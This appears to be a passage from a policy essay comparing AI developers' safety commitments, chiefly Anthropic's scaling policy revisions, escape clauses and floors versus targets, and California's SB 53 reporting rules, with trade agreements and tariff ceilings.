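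Some evidence from trade suggests that escape clauses lead parties to promise more, since countries with anti-dumping procedures accepted tighter tariff ceilings. But a government has to justify an anti-dumping duty to others, while an AI developer decides for itself whether its escape clause applies, usually without knowing much about its rivals' safeguards.

Such a clause can also become so broad that the promise no longer binds, as Williams and Freund describe at Anthropic. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version of the policy, it could do so if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In a competitive industry that might happen often. Williams and Freund add that using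 the clause would give Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that were false. An independent body could decide when the clause applies, but it would need confidential information from several competing companies.

Small, frequent commitments also raised contributions in the laboratory. Anthropic's regular risk reports are one example. The company has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

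This approach depends on each party seeing what the others have done, and developers reveal little about their security. Some safeguards also take years to build, so a series of small promises could fall behind the danger. And developers cannot take some decisions in small steps. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

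Anthropic is trying another remedy in its current policy, which separates a firm minimum from a revisable target. There is less evidence for this remedy than for the others, since it comes mainly from one company's experience over less than a year.

The most likely failure is that the floor only records what the company already does, while the target has no force. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them only if rivals fell short. For the most demanding measures, it now starts lower and goes further only if rivals do or it has a clear lead. They suggest firm commitments that would put little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of staff for each safety goal, or board approval before it releases a model above a set capability level.

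The floor and the target also have to be compatible. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy's requirements while adding the new goals, but rejected the idea because it would have given staff two conflicting plans for the same work. Such conflict is less of a problem when the target goes further in the same direction as the floor.

A developer could also publish its practices alongside its promises, as WTO members do with their tariffs. Readers could then see the overhang and tell whether a weaker promise led to weaker practice. Karnofsky saw a similar report affect decisions inside Anthropic. After the company published an account of its level 3 safeguards, staff discussing changes to them often pointed out that they would have to explain the changes in the next update. Anthropic now says in its policy that it will either keep its practices in line with what it has reported or disclose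 noteworthy changes.

SB 53 is a partial step in this direction. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a large developer must publish a report before releasing a new model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework.

But developers write these reports themselves and can leave out sensitive details. Publishing what they do could also recreate the original problem. If critics treat every published safeguard as a new minimum, developers have a reason to reveal less or to delay improvements they might later want to reverse, much as Japanese television makers appear to have held back their best designs.

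### A modest floor or an ambitious text

If developers must choose between modest promises that they will keep and ambitious ones that they may withdraw, the better choice depends on how likely they are to withdraw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modest safeguard would prevent 20% of the harm from misuse and that the developer is certain to maintain it. A demanding safeguard would prevent 50%, but the developer might abandon it and do nothing. The ambitious promise then prevents more harm on average only if the developer has a more than 40% chance of keeping it.

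But a developer that abandons an ambitious promise may still take some precautions. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped its commitment to pause. If the developer would have maintained the modest safeguard either way, the ambitious promise does not reduce direct protection, and it may lead to extra work while it lasts. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of finishing the level 3 safeguards in time.

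The harm then comes mainly from other people's reliance on the promise. A government might delay regulation because it believes a company will stop on its own, or a researcher might choose an employer for the same reason. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the change worried them less than it worried others. They prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company would not follow. Karnofsky adds that an achievable goal can motivate more effort than an impossible one, as a runner may go faster chasing a personal best than a world record.

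A modest floor is therefore usually more useful to outsiders who have to plan around a developer's promises than an ambitious text that the developer can rewrite. An ambitious goal can be more useful for motivating the company's own staff, provided that everyone knows it may change.

A fixed floor also loses value as AI models become more capable, because a safeguard that stops an amateur may not stop a well-funded team with a better model. A tariff ceiling of 30%, by contrast, will protect exporters about as well in ten years as it does today. Anthropic's floor for chemical and biological weapons is its current level of protection. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, the company plans to apply protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses. For the industry as a whole, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers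 would be unlikely to defeat.
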